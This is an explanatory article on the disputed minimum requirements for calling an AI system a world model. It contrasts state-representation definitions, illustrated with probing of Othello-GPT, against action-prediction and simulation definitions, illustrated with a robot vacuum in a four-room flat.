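# What a model must be able to do before it can be called a world model

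## What the term means and why its minimum is disputed

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal model of an environment that a system uses to predict how that environment will change and, on most accounts, how the system's own actions will change it. The environment may be a video game, a street, a chessboard or the customers of a company. Engineers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can try an action inside the model before trying it for real, which is cheaper and does less damage. Researchers also ask whether systems built for other purposes, such as language models and video generators, have learned one during training.

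Researchers disagree about how much a system must be able to do before it can be called a world model. Some require only a correct internal record of the current state of the world. Others also require the system to predict what an action would do, compare alternative futures, or meet a longer list of requirements that includes perception, memory and action.

### The loop, and a robot vacuum

Most definitions start from a loop that textbooks on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) have described for decades. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that generates explorable 3D scenes, describes the loop as well. An agent, which can be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that affects the state of the world. The agent never sees this state directly. It receives only observations, which inform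 its next action, and the loop repeats. This set-up is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process.

For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might work in a flat whose four rooms form a ring: hall, kitchen, living room, bedroom, and back to the hall. Each room is separated from the next by one of four doors, which can be open or shut. The people who live there move the doors when they like. The robot has a camera, and its charging dock is in the hall. Its battery is so poor that every attempt to drive through a doorway uses a quarter of a full charge, whether the robot gets through or bumps into a shut door.

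The *state* is everything about a world at one moment that matters for what happens next. In this toy flat, it consists of the room the robot is in, the positions of the four doors and the charge left. If the charge is measured in quarters, from empty to full, there are 4 rooms × 16 door combinations × 5 charge levels = 320 possible states. The state of a real flat would also include movable objects such as chairs. An *observation* is the partial evidence the robot receives about the state. Here it consists of a camera image of the room the robot is in and a battery reading. From the living room, the camera cannot show whether the door between the kitchen and hall is open. If the robot passed that door ten minutes ago and it was shut, the robot has to carry that information forward internally. A *latent state* is a learned model's internal summary of past observations, carried forward in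 this way. It is usually a long list of unlabelled numbers, and it can be wrong.

A *transition model* is a function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and an action:

p(next state | state, action)

Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, the door to the hall is open, and the action is "drive to the hall". A good transition model might give a probability of 0.9 to "in the hall, with a quarter less charge" and 0.1 to "still in the kitchen, with a quarter less charge", because the wheels sometimes catch on the sill. If the door is shut, the first probability drops to 0.

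A *rollout* is a simulated sequence of steps, made by feeding each predicted state back into the model with a new action. For example, the robot might start in the living room with half a charge, enough for two attempts. If both doors on the kitchen side are open and nobody touches them, a two-step rollout puts it in the hall with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the door between the kitchen and the hall is shut, that probability is 0, and the robot's battery runs out before it reaches the hall.

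A *policy* is a rule that maps observations, and sometimes a goal, to actions. "When the charge falls to half, leave by the nearest open door" is a policy, and following it requires no forecast. A *planner* is a procedure that uses a model's predictions to choose actions. For example, it would simulate the routes through the kitchen and the bedroom, then take the better one.

### From Craik to "World Models"

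The idea of a world model goes back at least to Kenneth Craik (1943), who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that thinking has three steps: translate an outside process into symbols, reason from those symbols to others, and translate the result back into events. He thought some machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, is an arrangement of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations so that its output rises and falls with the water level. Craik's account already included the agent's actions. He wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

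The phrase "world model" had a narrower meaning in early robotics. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a problem-solving program in which a world model was a collection of logical formulas describing a situation. The program searched for a sequence of operators that would turn the initial world model into one in which the goal could be proved true. In the vocabulary above, this world model describes a state, while the effects of actions are specified separately in the operators.

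Around 1990, neural network researchers took up the phrase, and its meaning changed. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a control network with a "model network". At each time step, the control network produced an action, and the model network used that action and the last input to predict the next input, including special "pain" and "pleasure" signals. The model network learned from its prediction errors and supplied the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) for improving the control network. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2020) dates this kind of pair to a 1990 technical report and calls the two networks the controller C and the world model M. Thrun, Möller and Linden also used the term in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990). They learned a model from interaction with an unknown environment,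 then ran a chain of copies of it to improve a proposed plan.

The term gained its present popularity much later, through Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which describes a game-playing agent with three parts. The vision part compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers, 32 of them for a car-racing game. The memory part, a recurrent neural network, predicted the next list from the current one, the action taken and a running summary of the past. The controller picked the actions and had only 867 adjustable parameters in the racing game, compared with more than four million in the vision part. Ha and Schmidhuber used "world model" to mean the vision and memory parts together, and excluded the controller.

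They then used the model in two different ways. In the racing game, the controller read the memory part's internal summary as an extra input and never simulated future steps. That alone raised the average score from 632 to 906, where 900 counts as solving the task. In VizDoom, a shooting game where the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the memory part's simulation of the game, which they called a dream. In the real game, the best of these controllers survived 1,092 time steps on average, and the task required 750. So even in the paper that people cite for the term, a world model provided useful features in one experiment and fully replaced the training environment in the other.

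### What people call a world model in 2026

In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) still ask what exactly constitutes a world model. They describe a narrow use of the term in reinforcement learning, where it means a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, and a broad use, where it means a general-purpose simulator that can support causal and counterfactual reasoning. Taken strictly, the narrow use would exclude the world model from the 2018 racing experiment, because only the controller had access to reward.

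The disagreement is clearest over video generators. World Labs, which says the term is among the "most overloaded" in AI, divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners, and counts a model that turns a text prompt into a cinematic drone shot as a renderer. Pang and Sayama (2026), in *Business World Model*, argue that two such video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo, are not world models because they do not explicitly support reasoning and planning. The system they do call a world model represents customers, products and subscriptions, and contains no images. In their case study, it estimates how candidate campaigns would affect a subscription company's cancellations and revenue. A language model interprets the manager's goal and explains the results, while a separate simulation engine does all the calculations.

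Commercial interest makes the dispute worse. In *WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？*, a *Beijing News* report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Wei Yingzi (韦英姿, 2026) observed that almost every company's definition fits its own products. Mei Tao, who runs a firm that generates video and other media, named three elements: representing a world, simulating it forward and constructing one. Luo Yihang, the head of a rival video company, said a world model must have perception and understanding, prediction and imagination, and action. The two lists share roughly one item. Zhang Lihua, a founder of the PhysX physics engine, used a different test, whether the model obeys physical law. Zhang thought that most current models, which learn from visual data, had something closer to a person's physical intuition, which is often right about the trend but not guaranteed to be. An investor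 described a robotics company that had pitched him good practical applications at the start of the year and a world model three months later.

That is one reporter's account of a trade fair, and marketing surely explains some of it. But marketing cannot explain why academic authors with no video product to sell set different minimum requirements for a world model.

### Four abilities, and what "minimum" can mean

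Four abilities are in dispute. *Prediction* is forecasting what comes next, such as the robot's next camera image. *State tracking* is keeping an internal record of the state correct as events change it. If the robot saw someone shut a door, the record should still show the door as shut after the robot turns away. *Counterfactual reasoning* is working out what would have happened in a case already observed if one thing had been different, such as whether the robot that ran out of battery in the kitchen would have reached the dock by going through the bedroom. *Action selection* is choosing what to do, such as which way to go round the ring.

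The third term, "counterfactual", is confusing because many authors use it for any alternative future. Zidan and colleagues, for example, use it for the question of what would happen if one turned left instead of right. That question is not counterfactual in the stricter sense, because it asks about the effect of an action not yet taken and doesn't require revisiting a past event.

An ability is a necessary condition if no system without it qualifies as a world model, and a sufficient one if every system with it does. Luo's list in Wei's report is a list of necessary conditions. Pang and Sayama treat support for planning as necessary when they exclude Sora. World Labs admits video models, and so treats producing convincing views as sufficient for one kind of world model. Much of the argument goes wrong over this distinction, since two people can agree that state tracking is necessary and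 still disagree about which systems qualify, if one thinks it is also sufficient and the other requires action prediction as well. Anyone proposing a minimum therefore has to state which conditions are each necessary and claim that together they are sufficient.

Abilities also differ from internal structure. An outsider can test for an ability by supplying inputs and checking outputs. A claim about structure is that some part of the system corresponds to some part of the world and changes along with it. Craik defined a model by its structure, as something with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, at least in the aspects under consideration. But he cared about models because of an ability they provide, which is to try out alternatives easily. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a thesis that builds on Craik, distinguishes the two, treating structural similarity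 as how a model represents its target and prediction as the model's core function.

Judging a system by its abilities can give a different result from judging it by its internal structure. Two robot vacuum cleaners might find their docks equally often for a year, one by updating an internal record for each of the four doors, the other by using a long list of situations and the move that worked in each. If only abilities count, and nobody tests the machines outside that year's situations, either both qualify as having a world model or neither does. If structure also counts, one may qualify and the other may not.

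### Too low and too high

A threshold for world models can be too low. Suppose the vacuum cleaner sets off at ten every weekday, with all the doors open, and goes round the ring in the same order. A table of which camera image followed which would predict the next image almost perfectly, but it would contain nothing about shut doors or going round the other way. Similarly, a printed tide table copied from the output of Craik's tide machine gives the same predictions as the machine for every date it covers, and none for any other date. If good prediction on familiar cases were enough, both tables would be world models, and the term would mean little more than "accurate".

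Schmidhuber described a related defect, which he called deadlock, in which a learning system's controller settles into repeating one action. The model network may predict the results of that action perfectly, so a score computed only on what happened would not reveal the defect, but the network has no chance to learn what other actions would do.

A threshold can also be too strict for any model to meet. Craik held that any working model differs from the process it imitates and is therefore "bound somewhere to break down". Ha and Schmidhuber quote Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, as saying that nobody carries a whole country in his head, only selected concepts and the relationships between them. Their own simulation of VizDoom could not keep track of the exact number of monsters in the room. A rule that required a model to capture every variable and every transition would therefore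 exclude the best-known world model in the literature, as well as every person's mental model of their surroundings.

Yet some omissions do ruin a model, as the same experiment shows. Ha and Schmidhuber could vary the simulation's "temperature", which sets how random its predictions are. Training at 1.15 produced the controller that did well in the real game, even though the simulation miscounted monsters. At 0.10, the simulated monsters stopped shooting fireballs, whatever the agent did. A controller trained there survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by a player pressing buttons at random.

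## The view that representing the state is enough

The weakest requirement that anyone defends in detail is only that a system represent the current state of its world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) do not require the system to predict the effects of actions, and they leave that question to future work. Their use of the term is close to its use in STRIPS, whose world model also left out the effects of actions.

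Proponents of this view set the threshold this low because people were arguing past one another. Some researchers hold that neural networks only mimic their training data, while others hold that networks build models of the process behind the data. That dispute is about what a network contains, and it comes up before any question of planning. Stronger proposals also need an account of what it takes to represent a state. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, cannot predict what will happen if it drives at a door unless something inside it registers whether the door is open. This view provides such an account, along with tests that researchers already know how to run.

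### Two routes from the world to the model

The definition starts with a network that turns observations X into outputs Y. The observations come from a world W by way of an observation function α, such as a camera. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg then cut the network in two at some intermediate point. The part before the cut, f₁, turns X into internal activity Z, and the part after it, f₂, turns Z into the output:

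W –α→ X –f₁→ Z –f₂→ Y

A world model M is a simplified picture of W that can also be found in Z. Their own illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner with a floor plan, and the flat with four doors works just as well. Let M be a list with one entry per door, "open" or "shut". Suppose the robot has just toured all four rooms and nobody has touched the doors since. One way to fill in the list is to walk round the flat and look, which is a function φ₁ from W to M. The other way is to take the internal activity that the robot's network computed from its camera images, and read the list from that activity with a function g. If the two routes always give the same list, Z contains M:

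φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Real networks make mistakes, so approximate equality is enough, and how close it must be depends on the context.

Without further limits, this definition would cover almost anything. A sufficiently elaborate g could work out the positions of the doors itself, as a person could from the video footage. That would show only that the footage contained the information and that f₁ had not destroyed it. The definition therefore requires both g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the usual choice is a linear function, which is a weighted sum of the activity values, or even the value of a single neuron. The input to φ₁ is the world itself, and in most cases nobody can write such a function down mathematically, so the definition accepts any function that a person can understand, such as a human labeller's judgement. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg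 admit that this class is vague.

Researchers find g with an established technique called probing. They pair a network's internal activity with the true value of some feature of the world, train a simple function (the probe) to predict that value from the activity, and test it on new cases.

Their worked example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to predict whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time. The table lists this "sentiment neuron" next to the robot.

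| Symbol | Review network | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world in which people wrote the reviews, including their emotions | The flat |
| α | Writing and collecting reviews | The camera |
| X | Review text | Camera images |
| f₁ | The network's intermediate calculations | The same |
| Z | Activity of the neurons | The same |
| f₂ | The network's final calculations | The same |
| Y | Next character | Motor command |
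| M | The writer's sentiment | Positions of the four doors |
| φ₁ | A human labeller's judgement | A person looking at the doors |
| g | Reading the value of one neuron | A weighted sum for each door |

The M in the review network is a single number, so a world model can be very small under this definition. The conditions that follow exclude most of the uninteresting cases.

### What the added conditions exclude

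A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could have read M directly from the input X. Otherwise the network should not be credited with learning it. For example, word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word, contain directions corresponding to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. But simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear version of the same directions. If a network takes such counts as input and its representations encode some geography, that geography may have come entirely from the input.

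Takens's theorem provides a more surprising example. If a network receives one measurement per time step of a system with n dimensions, the theorem shows that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 consecutive measurements contain a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system. A swinging pendulum has two dimensions, angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough to recover both. Subtracting one reading from the next already gives a good estimate of the speed, so finding the speed inside a network trained on angles does not by itself show that the network discovered it.

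Comparing simple functions of X with simple functions of Z is difficult, because X and Z may differ greatly in size and a linear function with more inputs can do more. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take one control from earlier work on probes, which is to replace f₁ with a random function. If no probe succeeds on the random function's output, the trained network is probably doing something that matters.

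Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, in effect turns the "learned" condition into a measurement. Garg trains predictors on a simple description of the input, without using the network at all, and calls their best score the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. What counts is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

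(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this test to a well-known claim that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, represents the coordinates of places in linear form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had already cautioned that more work was needed before anyone could call this a learned model. For places around the world, the spelling of a place's name explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates, while the probes explained 88% in the smaller Llama-2 and 91% in the larger. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, and the probes explained 22% and 36%. The evidence for a map of the world therefore passes the test, but the evidence for a map of New York does not, since the names there often include a borough or a street number. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these tests and set it at 100%, so the shares are approximate. The New York result doesn't depend on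 that choice, because it compares the probes directly with the floor.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could compute M from the output Y. If engineers train a network to report the sentiment of a review, we should expect to find sentiment represented inside it, because the task requires it. The review network that predicts the next letter meets the condition, since that letter reveals almost nothing about the writer's mood.

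A world model is *causal* if changing it changes the output in the way that M predicts. Without this condition, half of Z could contain an excellent map while f₂ used only the other half. In the strictest version, M determines the whole output. A small network that does modular (clock) arithmetic may meet this standard, but a chatbot is unlikely to. In the weaker version, M determines some aspect of the output. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron while the network generated text. The network produced negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one. The neuron affects the tone but doesn't determine the next character. A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider that paper's results unclear.

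The last term, *local*, loosens the definition, since a local world model need only hold for some states of the world. The example is a 2021 experiment on a language model tuned to follow descriptions of actions in a restricted setting. The model's activity contained a representation of the resulting situation, but there was no evidence that this representation had any effect when the text was about something else. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local world models may be the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

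### A perfect predictor without a model

All of these conditions except the last concern how internal activity relates to input or output, so nobody can check them from the network's answers alone. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defend looking at internal activity with the example of a tic-tac-toe program that stores every possible sequence of moves with the resulting board. The program would always give the right board, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They add that people who argue about language models usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to new kinds of input, which depends on how the system works.

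That second reason does not apply to the tic-tac-toe table, which is complete and so has no new inputs to handle. The table's fault is easier to see from the conditions. Its output is the board, so a model of the board could not be emergent. The model could not be learned either, because pieces in tic-tac-toe never move or change, and a linear function can compute the board from the list of moves. For the same reason, no network could have a learned model of the tic-tac-toe board in this sense. A fair test needs a game in which a linear function can't compute the board from the moves.

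### The Othello experiments

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A disc placed on move 5 may have flipped several times by move 40, so the list of moves shows which squares are full, but working out who owns them requires tracking the flips.

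Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was only the names of squares, such as E3, with no board or rules. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, the other from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

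They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% of squares for the version trained on random games, compared with about 25% for an untrained network.

A nonlinear probe might still be computing the board itself instead of reading it from the model, a doubt that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by training linear probes with new categories. The probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, with 99.6% accuracy. The old categories of "black", "white" and "empty"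 had hidden this linear representation because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot make that switch.

Garg's floors change how these results can be interpreted. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 100%, since the moves determine the board. Garg's richest simple description recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. It still got 80% of squares right in the black/white version, more than the linear black/white probe (74%). The linear "mine/yours" probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. That gap consists of the effects of flips, the part of the board that the network had to compute. This is the best evidence so far that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is learned in the required sense. It is probably emergent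 too, since many different boards allow the same legal moves.

The result doesn't seem to depend on one network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that linear board representations appear even in networks with a single layer and grow stronger with depth. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. They reported accuracy of up to 99% using an unsupervised method, which avoids training a probe on labelled boards.

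### Readable but unused

The standard objection to probing is that a probe can find information the network never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. You are playing Othello and keep hearing a voice call out moves, nearly all of them legal. You then discover two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your current position. The caller may be using the seeds to keep track of the game, or the seeds may be only a by-product. You could find out by moving a seed and listening for whether the next call fits the altered grid.

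Li, Hopkins and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more convincing because the network cannot have memorised moves for boards that never occur. Nanda and colleagues later got a similar effect by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity, which reduced the average error count from 2.72 to 0.10.

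So the network does use its board, but apparently not for everything. Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the correct board or the correct set of legal moves appeared first as the computation passed through the layers. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game there are few empty squares left and more of them are legal, so a shortcut may be good enough. Editing the board in this phase still changed the predictions as expected, which suggests that the network uses both the shortcut and the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that Othello-GPT has a world model along with a variety of "brittle heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that fail in some positions, and they accept that a world model may explain only part of a system's behaviour.

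The championship version is more worrying. Li, Hopkins and colleagues' nonlinear probe read its board with an error rate of about 9%. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports behavioural tests by another group showing that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Being able to read the board from a network therefore does not guarantee that the network treats identical positions the same way. The same caution applies to Llama-2's map of the world, since Garg's method measures what a probe can recover, not whether the model uses it. The objection succeeds against anyone who relies on probes alone, but it is much weaker against a definition that includes the causal condition, provided that researchers run the interventions.

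### A snapshot says nothing about change

A state representation describes only one moment, even if the network uses it. The robot's list of doors could be learned, emergent and causal without including the fact that driving at a shut door wastes a quarter of a charge. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge that their definition covers the representation of states and not the results of actions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) use "world model" in the same sense, which they call the interpretability sense, and distinguish it from the model of forward dynamics in reinforcement learning.

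A partial answer to this objection is that something must keep a record up to date if it stays correct while the world changes. After move 30, Othello-GPT's activity can match the board only if the network has accounted for the earlier flips. It cannot do this by applying them one after another, since a game can last 60 moves and the network has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's predictions moved towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

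*MetaOthello* provides stronger evidence that rules of change are involved. Chawla and colleagues trained single networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip. The same list of moves can then lead to two different boards. The networks used largely the same board representation for both games. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. A small part of the middle layers handled the difference between the rules. Adjusting that part let the researchers control which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both.

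Cao and colleagues tested the rules of ordinary Othello more directly, using three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes on the network's activity could distinguish illegal moves from legal ones, and one kind of illegal move from another. They also tried a detector that needs no labels for illegal moves and measures how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They left the question of causation for later work. Whether a move is legal is also a fact about the present board, so a network could represent it without representing what the move would do.

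Othello is also an unusually favourable case for the state-only view, because the network's input is a list of actions. A researcher can add a candidate move to the list, run the network and read the new board with a probe, so Othello-GPT can serve as a transition model even though nobody designed it as one. By contrast, a robot with a camera may keep a correct record of the doors simply because it keeps seeing them, without any rule for how they change or what its own movements do. This robot would satisfy Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, but it could not work out before setting off whether its battery would last as far as the dock.

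## The view that a model must predict what actions do

Many researchers in reinforcement learning and control would deny that such a robot has a world model. They require a world model to predict what an action will do before anyone takes it, and a record of the doors does not do that, however accurate it is.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the world-model company AMI Labs, contrasted two kinds of agent in his 2026 Lemley Lecture. One kind maps the state straight to an action and cannot predict the action's effect. The other predicts the consequences of possible actions and searches for those that accomplish the task, an approach LeCun traces to optimal control methods of the early 1960s. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he said he could not understand how anyone would build agents without "this ability of predicting the consequences of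 their actions before they do them".

A practical argument for this view is that a model that predicts what actions do remains useful when the goal changes. Suppose the owners move the robot vacuum's dock from the hall to the bedroom. A policy learned by trial and error that always takes the robot to the hall is now useless. But driving at an open door still usually works and uses a quarter of a charge, so a planner with a transition model needs only the new destination. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of transfer as a main benefit of a world model. One of its examples is a scuba diver, whose experience of moving under water may help with walking on the moon.

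They also write down how an agent would use the model's answers. For each candidate sequence of actions, the agent takes every future that the model considers possible, multiplies the progress towards the goal in that future by the future's probability, and adds up the results:

value of a plan = sum over futures of (goal progress × p(future | present state, plan))

Suppose the dock is back in the hall and the robot is in the living room with half a charge. The door between the kitchen and the hall is shut, and the other three are open. If reaching the hall counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the route through the kitchen is worth 0 and the route through the bedroom is worth 0.81, the chance of getting through two open doors. Calculating these values requires knowing both which doors are open and what happens when the robot drives.

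A model trained on recordings of actions does not automatically learn to predict what those actions do. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that something unobserved may have influenced both the choice of action and its result. For example, the robot's old controller may have tried the doorway to the hall only when the camera showed an open door, and succeeded 90% of the time. A model trained on those recordings without information about the door would predict a 90% chance of success for every attempt. If the door is really open half the time and a planner orders the robot to drive regardless, the true chance is 45%. Wang and colleagues therefore write the action as do(a), standard notation for an action that someone sets from outside.

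### Which parts are essential

In the formal set-up of *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an environment has a transition function, an observation function (what the agent would see in a given state) and a reward function (how good the result is for the task). A learned system can imitate any of these.

The action-based view requires only a transition model and some way of estimating the present state from past observations, since a prediction needs a starting state. Wang and colleagues make it optional to turn predicted states back into observations, and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans successfully without reconstructing its observations. Chu and colleagues place reward and the policy outside the world model, as things that use its predictions. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, likewise draws the world model, the cost and the actor that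 chooses actions as separate modules. Separating reward from the world model departs from the narrow usage in reinforcement learning, which includes a reward predictor, but it makes sense in the flat, where the location of the dock is the owners' preference and has nothing to do with how doors work.

A model trained to predict neither observations nor rewards can fail through what researchers call collapse, though. Its encoder (the part that turns observations into a latent state) could assign the same list of numbers to every camera image, and the transition model would then predict the next list perfectly but be useless. An observation model prevents this because one list can't reproduce many different images. MuZero's training to predict reward and value also forces its internal state to contain some information about the game. LeCun's designs predict neither observations nor rewards,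 so he adds training methods that keep the representation informative. No particular one of these methods is essential, but a model needs some way to ensure that its latent state carries information about the world.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun published his definition in 2024 as a formula. A 2026 overview of world models on the Calio blog restates it in two lines:

h(t) = Enc(x(t))

s(t+1) = Pred(h(t), s(t), a(t), z(t))

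The encoder Enc turns the current observation x(t) into a description h(t). The predictor Pred takes h(t), the previous estimate of the state s(t), a proposed action a(t) and an extra variable z(t), and returns the next state. For the robot, x(t) is the image of the kitchen, s(t) includes the bedroom door it saw ten minutes ago, and a(t) is "drive to the hall".

The variable z(t) represents whatever the observation does not determine. In the flat, it could have two values, "wheels clear the sill" and "wheels catch". Drawing the first value nine times out of ten reproduces the transition probabilities from the earlier example. LeCun notes that a planner can also consider every possible value and prepare for the worst case. If the robot were in the living room with half a charge, that planner would find no safe route, because the robot would be stranded if its wheels caught even once. A planner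 working with averages would accept the route with a 0.81 chance of success.

In a later slide, LeCun (2025) gives a shorter version, Pred(sx, a), and calls it a predictive model. This version has no separate variable for the previous state, so it can retain information about the bedroom door only if the input x already includes the past.

In the 2026 lecture, LeCun defined a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome. He added that world models should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generators. These exclusions do not follow from his definition. A simulator that takes an action and produces the next camera image also predicts the outcome of an intervention, but in more detail than LeCun recommends. He objects that much of that detail is irrelevant or unpredictable, and that models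 built to predict it do not work on noisy, continuous data such as video. That may be good engineering advice about how to build a model, but it does not determine what a world model has to be able to do.

Xing and colleagues reject most of LeCun's design, including his refusal to train on reconstructed observations, and define a world model as a generative model. But they share his minimum requirement that a world model predict what actions do, which their definition expresses as the familiar transition model p(s′ | s, a). This requirement is not universal. *A Step Toward World Models*, a 2025 robotics survey by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, lists several groups that make prediction from actions a core feature of world models, but it also cites NVIDIA, which defines them as systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos.

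### An agent trained inside its own model

The 2018 VizDoom experiment is still the clearest demonstration of what the action input contributes. In it, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned simulation of the game. They first trained the vision and memory parts on recorded play, then trained the controller with an evolutionary search, which tries many parameter settings and builds on the ones that score best.

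During this last stage the real game is switched off. Writing v for the compressed frame and m for the memory, each simulated step goes as follows:

1. The controller C chooses an action: a(t) = C(v(t), m(t)).
2. The memory part updates itself with that action: m(t+1) = RNN(m(t), v(t), a(t)).
3. The simulation draws the next compressed frame at random from the distribution that the new memory implies, and the loop starts again.

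If a(t) were removed from the second step, dodging left and standing still would lead to the same distribution of fireballs. Every controller would face the same dream, so the search would have no useful way to choose between them. More accurate passive prediction could not fix this. The racing experiment is weaker evidence for the requirement, because a summary learned without actions might also have helped that controller.

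But the same work shows that an action input is not enough. The low-temperature simulation also received the player's actions, but its monsters stopped shooting, and training in it was useless for the real game.

### When one step is too little

That failure motivates a stricter version of the view, which requires a model to simulate whole sequences well enough to base decisions on them. Chu and colleagues describe this version in a preprint that distinguishes three levels of capability.

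A *Predictor* forecasts one step, or a few, with no guarantee that its predictions stay accurate when chained together. A *Simulator* predicts which sequences of states are likely over a whole trajectory, given a starting state, a sequence of actions and the laws of the domain. An *Evolver* also revises its own model when its predictions keep failing. Suppose the owners lay a thick rug across the doorway between the living room and the bedroom, and half the robot's attempts there now fail. A Simulator would keep predicting a 0.9 chance of success, whereas an Evolver would trace the failures to that doorway, permanently correct its transition model, and check that its predictions for the other three doorways had not got worse.

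Chu and colleagues set three conditions for moving from Predictor to Simulator. *Long-horizon coherence* means that rollouts stay usable over the required number of steps instead of degrading immediately as errors accumulate. *Intervention sensitivity* means that changing the actions or starting assumptions alters the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction. *Constraint consistency* means that the predicted futures obey the laws of the domain, which may be physical laws, the rules of a computer program or social norms.

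They argue that none of these conditions implies the others. Three faulty models of the flat show this, because each fails exactly one condition.

The *forgetful* model predicts the next step well but loses the door positions during the rollout and replaces them with guesses. It responds properly to actions. Every move it simulates is also lawful, because the residents may move a door at any time and the simulated robot never passes through a door that the model currently represents as shut. But the model fails on coherence, because by the second step its prediction about the kitchen route depends on a guess, which makes the rollout unusable.

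The *routine* model learned only the robot's weekday tour round the ring, with the charge falling by a quarter at each doorway. Its predicted sequence is coherent and lawful throughout, but the model fails on sensitivity because it predicts the same tour even if we tell it that the robot will go round the other way.

The *tireless* model tracks rooms and doors correctly over any number of steps and predicts the right room for each order. However, it fails on constraint consistency because the simulated charge never falls. A planner that relied on this model would send the robot through six doorways on one battery.

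Each model fails one condition but passes the other two, so meeting any two conditions does not guarantee the third. Chu and colleagues add that meeting one condition can make another harder to meet in practice, for example when strictly enforcing a domain's laws makes the rollouts more stable but less responsive to actions.

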